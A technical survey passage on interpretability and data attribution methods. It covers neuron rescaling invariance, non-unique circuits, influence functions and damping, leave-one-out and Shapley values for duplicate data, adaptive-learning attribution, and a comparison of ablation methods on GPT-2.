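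In *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, Asiaee (2026) tested how rescaling a ReLU network's neurons affects a pruning method that removes the neurons whose activations vary least across inputs. After rescaling by factors between 0.01 and 100, the overlap between the sets of neurons kept (neurons kept both times, divided by neurons kept at least once) fell to 0.35, when choosing at random would give about a third. Multiplying each variance by the squared length of the neuron's outgoing weights kept the overlap at 1.0, because rescaling a neuron by $a$ multiplies its variance by $a^2$ and divides that squared length by $a^2$. A test of accuracy can miss such a failure. In a separate experiment on a vision transformer, every pruning method, including random pruning, ended within 0.7 percentage points of the original accuracy after fine-tuning.

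This requirement depends on the architecture. With a smooth nonlinearity such as GELU, rescaling a neuron changes the function, so the score need not be invariant to rescaling.

### Equal behaviour with different circuits

Networks with the same behaviour might still contain the same working parts, even if those parts are in different places. A circuit is a part of a network that reproduces a behaviour. If behaviour determined the circuit, one could match units by their roles in it and recover a stronger version of implementation invariance.

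Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and then ran every possible sub-network on its own. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly. These circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, meaning ways to label their neurons as logic gates. The researchers also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where swapping internal states had the effect expected from the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

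The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, because a circuit did not have to be minimal and some may contain others. The incompatible algorithms are harder to dismiss. They mean that a neuron's role can remain undetermined even when the weights are fixed, not just the function.

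In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) separately trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to track whether a sequence of bits contains an odd number of ones. All 30 answered every sequence correctly. The researchers then ran each network on one input while replacing the activations of some units with those from a run on a second input. They tried every set of units to find the smallest one that switched the output to the second input's answer more than 90% of the time. That set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

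They did the same with six language models of the GPT-2 small design, five of which differ only in their random seed. The models had to complete sentences like "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to" with the right name. For each model they tried all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between words) on 2,048 pairs of prompts. Accuracy was between 98.9% and 99.8%. OpenAI's original model needed three heads, and the other five needed two.

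Part of this difference comes from the threshold. At 95% instead of 90%, some of the five seed models need three heads. One of them went from two heads to three and back during the second half of training, while its accuracy hardly changed. Implementation invariance also requires equal functions, which is a stronger condition than equal accuracy. He and colleagues built an example of equal functions using two small noisy networks with exactly the same relation between input and delayed output. The signal passes through every other unit in one network and follows a single chain in the other.

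### Whether different circuits can be one mechanism

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) draw nearly the opposite conclusion from circuits that look just as different. They studied five Pythia language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a task of copying a word from earlier in a sequence. They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They found circuits with ACDC, an automated method that repeatedly deletes connections whose removal barely changes the output. Three runs for each condition and model gave 75 circuits.

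The circuits differed a great deal. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared about 39% of their combined connections, and two from different bands shared about 37%. To test whether the differences had any function, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections common to all conditions and added those that ACDC had found for only one band. The added connections improved accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on the band they came from. In all models but the smallest, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the common ones lacked, and swapping internal states between bands worked at least 94% of the time. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC picks one of many interchangeable sets of connections.

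A test might find no difference only because it is insensitive. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules that used different components, and their method detected the difference. Some of their other results fit the conclusion less well. In the largest model, the connections common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, and circuits from common words reached only 72% accuracy on rare ones. They attribute the second result to those circuits being smaller.

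Their experiment compares circuits within one model, so it cannot show that two models share a mechanism. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to test for a shared mechanism without matching units. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test this, they make variants of each network by altering parts outside its circuit. They check whether a network's internal representations resemble those of its own variants more closely than those of the other network. If not, the two networks count as equivalent.

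They calibrated the test on 600 transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Each transformer implements one of six hand-written algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Agreement was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and was 0.01 between sorting and counting. On a sentence-completion task like the one above, Pythia and GPT-2 models agreed strongly within each family (0.73 and 0.92) but weakly across families (0.13), as earlier manual studies of their circuits had suggested. But models in one family also share training data, which could make their representations similar whatever algorithm they use.

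Even if these researchers are right, the axiom still doesn't apply to individual units in models that share a mechanism. Two models could sort a list in the same way, one using two heads and the other three, and there is no rule for comparing two scores with three. One could compare the total score for each step of the algorithm, but only once someone has identified the steps. Until then, the defensible requirement is that scores stay the same under changes that map each unit to a known counterpart. Different head scores in two separately trained models are not, on their own, evidence against the attribution method.

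### The axiom for training examples

Two training procedures can use the same data set even if their models share no neurons, so their scores can always be compared example by example. The examples determine the trained function, so the natural version of the axiom concerns the map from data sets to functions: *if two procedures produce the same function from every data set, each training example should get the same score under both*.

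Two training procedures should count as the same only if they agree on every data set. Suppose one procedure predicts the mean of the training values and another predicts the median. On the values 0, 4, 5, 6 and 10, both predict 5. Without the 10, the mean is 3.75 and the median is 4.5, so that example should not get the same score under both procedures.

*A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss* (2024) divides data attribution methods into those that retrain models on subsets of the data and those that use gradients of the original model. Leave-one-out and Shapley scores belong to the first group, and they easily meet the requirement that equivalent training procedures get the same scores. Both are weighted sums of marginal contributions to $v(S)$, the utility of the function trained on the subset $S$. If two procedures produce the same function from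 every $S$, and utility depends only on the function, as test accuracy does, then they have the same $v$ and hence the same scores. If training is random, the procedures must also have the same probability of producing each function from each $S$.

Scores built from gradients along the training path can fail. Suppose a model is a single number $\theta$, trained by gradient descent in very small steps on two examples with values 1 and 3. The loss on a value $y$ is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$, and the test value is 2. Whether $\theta$ starts at 0 or at 4, it ends at 2. In fact both procedures end at the mean of any data set with at least one example. (With no data, each stays at its starting point, so a Shapley calculation would need an agreed value for the empty set.)

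TracIn and similar methods score each example by how much its share of each training step reduces the test loss. When training starts from 0, the example with value 1 helps until $\theta$ reaches 1, then does equal harm by pulling $\theta$ back, so its score is 0. The example with value 3 gets a score of 2, which is the entire drop in test loss. When training starts from 4, the scores swap. The leave-one-out scores are equal from either start, because removing either example raises the test loss by one half.

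Whether this counts against such methods depends on what someone wants to know. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) criticises influence functions for using only the final parameters and ignoring what each example did during training. Measuring what an example did in one particular run requires a score that depends on the training path, but the axiom suits someone asking how the trained model depends on its data.

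### Why exact influence functions pass and damped ones fail

An influence function estimates how a result changes when one example's weight in the loss changes slightly. At an exact optimum, the estimate is the same however the parameters are written, even though it uses gradients with respect to them.

Let $\theta^*$ minimise the training loss $L$, and let $\theta_\varepsilon$ minimise $L + \varepsilon\,\ell(z)$, where $\ell(z)$ is the loss on example $z$. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) starts from the fact that the gradient vanishes at the new minimum: $\nabla L(\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\nabla\ell(z, \theta_\varepsilon) = 0$. Differentiating at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives $H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -\nabla\ell(z)$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$. For a result $m$, such as the loss on a test example,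 the chain rule then gives

$$I(z) = -\nabla m^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z).$$

Now write the parameters as a smooth, invertible function $\theta = \varphi(\psi)$ of new parameters $\psi$, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of $\theta$ with respect to $\psi$. Every gradient $g$ becomes $J^\top g$, and the Hessian becomes

$$\tilde H = J^\top H J + \sum_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_k}\,\nabla^2\varphi_k .$$

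At the optimum each $\partial L/\partial\theta_k$ is zero, so the sum disappears and $\tilde H^{-1} = J^{-1}H^{-1}J^{-\top}$. Substituting this into the formula gives

$$-(J^\top\nabla m)^\top\, J^{-1}H^{-1}J^{-\top}\,(J^\top\nabla\ell(z)) = -\nabla m^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z).$$

All the factors of $J$ cancel because the minimum of $L + \varepsilon\,\ell(z)$ is the same model in any coordinates. If training stops before the optimum, the sum remains and the invariance can fail, unless $\varphi$ is linear, which makes its second derivatives zero.

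A plain dot product of gradients has no Hessian to cancel the change, so it becomes $\nabla m^\top JJ^\top\nabla\ell(z)$. This equals the original dot product for all gradients only if $JJ^\top$ is the identity, as it is for a rotation.

Damping causes a similar problem. Practitioners often replace $H$ with $H + \lambda I$, because $H$ is hard or impossible to invert. Doing this in the new parameters is equivalent to using $H + \lambda(JJ^\top)^{-1}$ in the old ones, so the amount of damping in each direction depends on the coordinates. For example, let $H$ be the identity, let the test gradient be $(1, 1)$, and let training examples P and Q have gradients $(1.5, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Rescale the second parameter so that $\theta_2 = 10\psi_2$. Leaving out the minus sign, the scores are:

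| Score | P before | Q before | P after | Q after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 100 |
| Exact influence | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Damped influence, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

The model hasn't changed, but Q overtakes P under both the dot product and the damped score.

Damping is hard to avoid in ReLU networks. Scaling up a neuron's incoming weights and scaling down its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged, so without weight decay the loss is flat in that direction and $H$ has no inverse. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) notes that the same rescaling has undermined attempts to measure the flatness of a minimum from the Hessian.

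If rescaling produced the only flat directions, we could avoid damping by solving $Hx = \nabla\ell(z)$ and using $-\nabla m^\top x$ as the score. The solutions differ only along flat directions, where $\nabla m$ has no component because the function doesn't change, so they all give the same score. But large networks can also have flat directions that change the test prediction without changing the training loss. Then no unique optimum exists, and *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that neural networks usually violate the formula's assumptions.

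Weight decay can add the same $\lambda I$ to the Hessian as damping does, but it is part of the loss that training minimises. A change of parameters therefore transforms it along with everything else, and the derivation above still holds. For a network trained without weight decay, one can check a damped score by rescaling some ReLU neurons at random and recomputing the scores. If the ranking of the training examples changes, it depends on the arbitrary scale of the weights.

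## Defining removal for a training example

Sensitivity (a) compares an input with a baseline that differs from it in one feature. Translated literally to training data, it says that if the data set and a baseline data set differ only in example $i$, and training on them gives different results, then example $i$ must get a non-zero score. The obvious baseline is the empty set, which corresponds to an untrained model. But only a data set with a single example differs from the empty set in one example, so the axiom places no constraint on the scores for a data set of 50,000 images.

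The baseline could instead be 49,999 of the images. The axiom then applies only to the omitted image, so each image needs its own baseline. Completeness, however, requires one baseline for all units, because the scores have to sum to a single difference.

People who score training examples usually want the comparison with the other 49,999 images anyway. They ask what the model would be like without the example. If $N$ is the full training set and $v$ the utility function, the leave-one-out effect of example $i$ is

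$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

This suggests a stronger version of sensitivity, which requires a non-zero score whenever $\mathrm{LOO}_i \neq 0$. The Shapley value satisfies it if adding an example never lowers the utility, because the leave-one-out effect is one of the marginal contributions it averages and no negative contribution can cancel it. If adding an example can lower the utility, the stronger version can fail. Suppose training on example 1 alone makes a model worse than an untrained one, $v(\{1\}) = -1$, training on example 2 alone changes nothing, $v(\{2\}) = 0$, and training on both gives $v(\{1,2\}) = 1$. Example 1 contributes $-1$ if added first and $1$ if added second, so its Shapley value is 0, even though removing it from the full set lowers the utility from 1 to 0.

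The leave-one-out effect also leaves open how to obtain the model without the deleted example, whereas setting a pixel to black completely specifies the altered input.

### Retraining and reweighting

The most direct way to remove a training example is to delete it and train again from scratch. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) calls this cold-start retraining and distinguishes it from warm-start retraining, which continues from the existing model's parameters. If the training loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum, both procedures end at the same parameters. A neural network's loss usually has many minima, and the one that training reaches depends on the starting point, the random seed and the order of the data.

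Retraining requires a new training run for every example, so researchers often estimate its result with influence functions. These use the slope derived earlier, the rate at which the best parameters change with an example's weight in the loss. If the loss is an average over $n$ training examples, deleting example $z$ takes away a weight of $1/n$, and the estimate extends the slope that far in a straight line:

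$$\theta_{-z} \approx \theta^* + \frac{1}{n} H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z, \theta^*).$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the existing model and $\theta_{-z}$ is the optimum without the example. The sign is opposite to that in the earlier derivation because the weight now falls. The estimate extrapolates from a very small change in weight to full deletion, so it is good only if the parameters change almost in proportion to the weight. This is often reasonable with thousands of examples, because $1/n$ is small. The larger problem is that the formula assumes there is a single optimum and the model has reached it.

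### What influence functions estimate in a neural network

Bae and colleagues split the difference between cold-start retraining and a practical influence estimate into five parts:

1. *Warm-start gap*: the estimate starts from the existing model, while cold-start retraining begins again.
2. *Proximity gap*: damping, which replaces $H$ with $H + \lambda I$, has the same effect as penalising any movement away from the existing parameters.
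3. *Non-convergence gap*: people usually stop training before the optimum, so some of the change after retraining comes from further training.
4. *Linearisation error*: the estimate replaces a curve with a straight line.
5. *Solver error*: for large networks, one can solve the linear system with $H$ only approximately.

They regard only linearisation and solver error as errors. The three gaps arise because the influence function answers a different question from retraining. To state that question exactly, they define the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If $\theta^s$ are the parameters when training stopped and $f(\theta, x_i)$ is the model's output on training input $x_i$, it is the solution of

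$$\arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(f(\theta, x_i),\, f(\theta^s, x_i)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\,\ell(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta - \theta^s\rVert^2 .$$

The first term keeps the predictions on the training data close to those of the existing model. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, the loss at the new output minus the linear approximation to the loss around the old output. For squared error, $\frac{1}{2}(y - t)^2$, it is half the squared distance between the two outputs, whatever the label $t$. The second term subtracts the example's share of the loss, and the third keeps the parameters close to $\theta^s$. Without the second term, the existing model is optimal for this objective even if training stopped early, so any change in the solution comes from removing the example.

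For instance, let the model be a single number $\theta$ with loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$ on a value $y$. The training set has 100 values with a mean of 2. Gradient descent in very small steps starts at 0 and stops early, at 1.5. We then remove one example whose value is 1:

| Definition of removal | Change in $\theta$ |
|---|---|
| Retrain from 0 for the same time | +0.0076 |
| Continue from 1.5 to the new optimum | +0.5101 |
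| PBRF, $\lambda = 0$ | +0.0051 |
| Influence function, $\lambda = 0$ | +0.0050 |
| PBRF or influence function, $\lambda = 1$ | +0.0025 |

Continuing to the optimum gives a change a hundred times larger than the PBRF does, but 0.5 of that change would have happened without removing anything. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are arguably more useful than retraining where unfinished training causes the mismatch. In the last row, damping halves the result, and its strength is a setting of the method.

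Bae and colleagues trained networks, removed 20 random examples one at a time, and compared the influence estimates with each alternative. For a small fully connected network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the estimated changes in test loss had a correlation of 0.98 with the PBRF, 0.22 with warm-start retraining and $-0.55$ with cold-start retraining. Across five architectures, the correlation ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 with the PBRF and from $-0.55$ to 0.45 with cold-start retraining. Rankings agreed less consistently, and for LeNet, a small convolutional network, the rank correlation with the PBRF was only 0.52.

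For regularised logistic regression, which has a single optimum, all five parts of the mismatch were small and influence functions predicted the results of retraining. In a two-layer transformer language model, unfinished training accounted for the largest part of the mismatch. Linearisation error rose sharply as the researchers removed a larger share of the data, so an estimate that works for one example may not work for a whole source.

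The correlations are high partly because the PBRF has the same starting point and damping as the influence function. They show that the linear approximation and the solver work well, but not that the PBRF is what a user needs. Bae and colleagues point out that it is enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. Someone who plans to delete data and train a new model needs to know the effect of retraining, which influence functions did not predict in these networks.

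### When later data depend on the learner

All of these definitions assume that removing one example leaves the others unchanged. This assumption fails in reinforcement learning, because the learner's behaviour affects which data it collects next. It also fails for language models trained further on their own outputs. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) studies what removing one interaction can mean in such cases.

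Suppose a shop's recommender stores one number $s$, its preference for product A over product B. $s$ starts at 0, and the recommender shows A if $s > 0$ and B otherwise. In round 1, a review of A adds 1 to $s$, so the recommender shows A in round 2. The customer's reaction adds nothing, and $s$ ends at 1. If the recommender had skipped the first update, it would have shown B in round 2, and the customer would have disliked B enough to add 3 to $s$.

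If we keep the record of round 2 and only skip the update from round 1, the final preference is 0, so the review contributed $+1$. If we instead let the altered recommender collect new data in round 2, the final preference is 3, so the review contributed $1 - 3 = -2$. The review favoured A, but it also prevented a more informative trial of B. Rege also gives an example in which the two definitions give contributions of opposite signs. The learner in that example is a bandit, which repeatedly chooses between actions and observes only the reward of the one it chose.

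Rege calls the first definition *replay* and the second *conditional intervention*. Let $z_{1:T}$ be the recorded interactions in rounds 1 to $T$, and let $F$ measure the final learner. Write $\theta(z_{1:T})$ for the learner after ordinary training on the record, and $\theta^{-t}(z_{1:T})$ for the learner that sees interaction $t$ but doesn't update from it. The effects of skipping the update are

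$$\Delta^{\text{replay}}_t = F\big(\theta^{-t}(z_{1:T})\big) - F\big(\theta(z_{1:T})\big),$$

$$\Delta^{\text{int}}_t = \mathbb{E}\big[F\big(\theta^{-t}(z_{1:t}, Z')\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[F\big(\theta(z_{1:t}, Z)\big)\big].$$

Here $Z$ is the random data the ordinary learner would collect after round $t$, and $Z'$ is what the altered learner would collect. If later data don't depend on the learner, $Z$ and $Z'$ have the same distribution, and the second effect is the average of the first over possible continuations.

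Rege argues that an attribution method is not fully specified until its designer has fixed three things:

- the *unit*, such as an item in a data set or one interaction at a particular time;
- the *future*, meaning whether later data stay as recorded, change for a limited time or change freely;
- the *target*, such as the final model, an intermediate checkpoint or an estimate of performance.

Methods with similar names often differ on these choices. For example, Rege notes that one approach to online reinforcement learning scores only recent interactions by their effect on a nearby checkpoint. These scores can measure that effect correctly and still differ from the interactions' effect on the final learner.

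Conditional intervention is also harder to calculate. Rege proves that records of past training are not enough in general, even for someone who knows how likely every continuation was and how the altered learner would respond to each. One also needs to know how likely each continuation would have been with the altered learner. The records are enough if the learner affects later data only through its choice of actions, the probabilities of those choices are known, and the original learner had some chance of taking any action the altered learner might take. One can then reweight each recorded continuation by how much more or less likely the altered learner was to take the same actions.

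The choice of future also determines which axioms make sense. Under replay, every subset of the recorded interactions has a utility, so the Shapley value exists. Under conditional intervention, skipping an early update leads to later interactions that are not in the record. Each recorded interaction still has an effect, but there is no fixed set of interactions to divide a total among. One could score each round instead, whatever happens in it, but the score would then belong to a point in time rather than a piece of data.

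### Duplicates

Even with a fixed data set and exact retraining, redundancy is a problem when we remove one example at a time. Suppose the training set consists of $m$ copies of one example, and the model needs only one of them, so $v(S) = 1$ if $S$ contains at least one copy, and $v(\emptyset) = 0$.

If $m = 1$, removing the example lowers the utility from 1 to 0. If $m \geq 2$, at least one copy remains after any single removal, so every leave-one-out effect is $1 - 1 = 0$. To compute the Shapley value, we add the copies in random order. A copy raises the utility by 1 if it is added first and by 0 otherwise. Each copy is equally likely to be first, so each has a Shapley value of $1/m$.

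The Shapley values sum to 1, as efficiency requires, and the leave-one-out effects sum to 0. A method whose scores always equal the effects of single removals therefore cannot also be complete. With other data the sum can be too large. If the model needs all $m$ examples to reach a utility of 1 and has a utility of 0 with any fewer, each leave-one-out effect is 1 and they sum to $m$. The sum is always correct when each example adds the same amount to every coalition.

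The conflict comes from the rule that an example gets no credit if its removal changes nothing. The converse, which requires a non-zero score for every non-zero effect, doesn't cause the conflict, since removing one copy has no effect when $m \geq 2$. The dummy axiom resembles the first rule, but it gives zero only to an example that adds nothing to *any* coalition. Each copy adds 1 to the empty coalition, so the axiom doesn't apply.

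*Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in an experiment with a real classifier, which predicts the majority label among the five training points nearest to a test point. In a small two-dimensional data set, only three points had a non-zero leave-one-out effect. Copying every point once reduced all the effects to zero, while most of the non-zero Shapley values stayed non-zero.

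For two classes and equal votes, we can see why. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the labels of the three nearest original points. After copying, the five nearest points have labels $a, a, b, b, c$. If $a$ and $b$ agree, they win, and if they differ, $c$ decides, so the prediction is the majority of $a$, $b$ and $c$. Removing one copy of the nearest point leaves $a, b, b, c, c$, which has the same majority by the same argument. Removing a copy of either of the other two doesn't change it either, so no single removal can affect the prediction. (Copying also changes the classifier, which now depends on three original points instead of five.)

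Models that minimise a smooth loss do not ignore an extra copy completely, because it adds weight to the loss. Take $m$ copies of the value 1 and a model that minimises $\frac{m}{2}(\theta - 1)^2 + \frac{1}{2}\theta^2$, where the second term is a penalty that pulls $\theta$ towards 0. The solution is $\theta = m/(m+1)$. If we use $\theta$ itself as the utility, removing one copy lowers it by $\frac{1}{m(m+1)}$, and an influence function predicts a fall of $\frac{1}{(m+1)^2}$:

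| Copies | Total utility | Leave-one-out effect of each copy | Sum of these effects | Influence estimate for each copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.009 | 0.091 | 0.008 |

The effects never reach zero, but with ten copies they sum to a tenth of the total. Changing a copy's weight by a very small amount instead of deleting it doesn't help, because the influence estimates shrink in the same way.

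### Removing several examples that overlap

Neither kind of score predicts the effect of removing several copies. The Shapley values of $m - 1$ copies sum to $(m-1)/m$, but removing those copies has no effect. Removing all $m$ copies causes a drop of 1, even though their leave-one-out effects sum to 0.

This matters for pruning, where people delete the lowest-scoring data so that training takes less compute. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber, 2026) extends the duplicate game to several clusters. Cluster $k$ has $n_k$ points and contributes utility $u_k$ if at least one of them is present. By the same argument as before, each point has a Shapley value of $u_k/n_k$, and only a point that is alone in its cluster has a non-zero leave-one-out effect.

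Their example has eight points in clusters of three, two, two and one. If each cluster is worth 1, we can delete four points without any loss by keeping one from each cluster. But deleting points from the lowest Shapley value up starts with the three worth one third each, which removes the entire largest cluster. Leave-one-out scores don't prevent this, because seven of the eight points are tied at zero.

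If utility is test accuracy and the test set has the same proportions as the training set, $u_k$ is proportional to $n_k$ and all points have the same Shapley value. Pruning by Shapley value then amounts to deleting points in an arbitrary order. (Banzhaf values, a related kind of score, still favour points in small clusters.)

*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, 2026) calculates how much is lost in the opposite task, choosing which data to keep. It defines an example's value as a function of the examples already chosen. Leave-one-out evaluates this function with the rest of the data set already chosen, and the Shapley value averages it over many subsets. Neither number shows whether a near-copy of the example has already been chosen.

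Suppose a large pool contains $r$ equally large and equally useful groups of interchangeable examples. Every example then has the same score, so choosing the $k$ highest scores with random tie-breaking is a random draw. On average it covers about

$$r\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)^{k}\right)$$

groups. For ten groups and ten choices this is 6.5. Choosing examples one at a time, and recalculating what each would add, covers all ten.

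In a synthetic test with ten classes, the ten examples with the highest estimated Shapley values covered 6.0 classes on average and gave a test accuracy of 0.615, barely above the 0.601 from ten random examples. The ten with the highest leave-one-out effects gave 0.263. A greedy method that selected for class coverage reached 9.7 classes and an accuracy of 0.895. With 50 examples, the greedy method reached 0.942 but lost most of its lead over Shapley values (0.924) and random choice (0.897). Leave-one-out still reached only 0.464.

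Bai and Zhi also tested Shapley values on CIFAR-10 images, using features from a pretrained vision model. The ten highest-scoring images covered 5.3 of the ten classes and gave an accuracy of 0.433, below the 0.541 from a random choice. Using the same scores to pick the top image from each class raised the accuracy to 0.682. So the scores contained useful information about individual images, but using it required knowing what else was in the selection.

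The formula depends on equally large groups. With nine unique examples and one group of 91, a score that favours rare examples covers more groups than a random choice. Looking for coverage also failed on Waterbirds, a set of bird images where the model's features did not separate the groups that mattered.

Brajovic and colleagues choose the whole set to keep instead of ranking examples. Their method penalises a set for giving some test examples more support than they need. With some tuning for each data set, it had the best accuracy in 28 of 36 combinations of data set and size. The optimal sets for different sizes were not always nested. A point in the optimal set of one size could be missing from a larger optimal set, so no fixed ranking can reproduce these choices.

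### Whether the collinearity theorem covers duplicates

Two strongly correlated (collinear) features resemble two copies of an example, because a model can often rely on either. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can have three properties together:

- *faithful*: if a model gives feature $j$ a higher score than feature $k$, the ranking puts $j$ above $k$;
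- *stable*: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce;
- *complete*: the ranking puts one feature of every pair above the other.

Completeness here means having no ties. It has nothing to do with scores that sum to a total.

The proof assumes that one possible model scores $j$ above $k$ and another scores $k$ above $j$. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say $j$ above $k$. A stable ranking keeps this order for both models, so it is unfaithful to the second. The conclusion depends on the assumption, which Caraker and colleagues support with a symmetry argument. If two features are interchangeable in the data, random training should favour each of them equally often. They report that rankings were unstable in 68% of 77 public data sets.

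The proof doesn't require the units to be features, so it extends to two copies of a training example if the first copy scores higher in one training run and the second scores higher in another. This can happen with scores that follow the training path, such as TracIn. Suppose $\theta$ starts at 0, the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2$, and training on each copy of the value 1 moves $\theta$ halfway to 1. The copy that comes first lowers the loss by 0.375 and the other by 0.094. Reversing their order swaps the scores, so the theorem applies.

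The assumption doesn't apply to exact leave-one-out effects or Shapley values when the utility depends only on which examples are present. Exact copies then add the same amount to every coalition and always have equal scores. A ranking that always puts the first copy on top is arbitrary but stable, complete and faithful, because no run gives the second copy a higher score. If each utility comes from a single random training run, noise can make the copies' estimated scores differ, and their order can reverse in another run. The assumption then holds for the estimates.

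To fix this for features, Caraker and colleagues average the scores over many trained models and accept ties. On synthetic data, averaging over 25 models cut the rate at which pairs of correlated features changed order from 16–19% to 3–4%. In the example above, averaging the TracIn scores over both orders also produces a tie, with each copy scoring about 0.234. The ranking is then incomplete, but the two scores still sum to the whole drop in loss.

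## Defining removal for a neuron or attention head

Ablating a neuron or attention head means replacing its output while the trained model runs. All the other weights keep the values they learned with the component in place, whereas retraining without an example lets every weight adjust to the example's absence.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) argue against retraining because the score should describe the model being studied, and retraining would produce a different one. They also consider training with dropout, which switches off random components so that later layers learn to treat a zero as missing information. Zeroing a component would then remove it cleanly, but dropout also encourages the network to perform the same function with many components, which changes the importance that the researcher wanted to measure.

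With the weights fixed, the definition of removal comes down to what replaces the component's output.

### Replacement values and the questions they answer

Let $A(x)$ be the component's output on input $x$, and let $M_A(x, a)$ be the model's prediction when $a$ replaces that output. Li and Janson score the component by the average loss of the altered predictions, measured against the model's own original predictions $M(x)$:

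$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big)\big].$$

For example, suppose $A(x)$ is 1 on half of the inputs and 3 on the other half, and the later layers square it, so the model outputs 1 or 9. With squared error as the loss, four common replacements give four different scores:

| Ablation | Replacement | Altered output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| Mean | the average activation, 2 | 4 | 17 |
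| Resample | the activation on a random input, 1 or 3 | 1 or 9 | 32 |
| Optimal | the constant with the lowest loss, $\sqrt{5}$ | 5 | 16 |

*Zero ablation* sets the component's output to zero. In a transformer this is the same as deleting the component, because each attention head and MLP block adds its output to the residual stream. *Mean ablation* replaces the component's output with its average, which García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, point out amounts to replacing the component with a constant bias. A score from either method therefore describes a smaller model that someone pruning the original could build.

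*Resample ablation* replaces a component's activation with its activation on another input. This keeps the activation realistic but can give later layers false information. Li and Janson distinguish *deletion*, the loss of information, from *spoofing*, the insertion of false information. In their example, a classifier relies on one component to distinguish two inputs. Without that component's information, the classifier does best by assigning each label a probability of one half, which gives a loss of $\log 2$. If it receives the activation from the other input, it assigns probability one to the wrong label, and the loss is infinite.

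Li and Janson's own proposal, *optimal ablation*, replaces the component's output with the constant that gives the lowest expected loss. This measures how well the rest of the model could do without any information from the component about the current input. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do better, because a random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses for constants, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest of them. In the example, the loss due to deletion is therefore 16, and the extra 25 under zero ablation comes from the choice of 0. If the later layers were linear, the mean would be optimal under squared error. Real networks have no formula for the best constant, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

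Researchers also use *counterfactual ablation*, which replaces the component's activation with its activation on a matched prompt that differs only in what the task is about. This measures how much of that difference passes through the component. Researchers have to design the matched prompts for each task, and the replacement still carries information about everything the two prompts share.

### How much the scores change

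Li and Janson compared these methods on GPT-2 small, using the same kind of name-completion task that He and colleagues used. They scored all 156 attention heads and MLP blocks one at a time. For counterfactual ablation, they replaced the names with random other names.

| Ablation | Average score | Optimal score as a share of this one (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
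| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation gives a score about nine times the one from optimal ablation. The ranking of components also changes, and the zero-ablation ranking agrees least with the counterfactual one. Optimal and counterfactual scores are close for the median component, but their averages differ by a factor of eight, so a minority of components must account for most of that gap.

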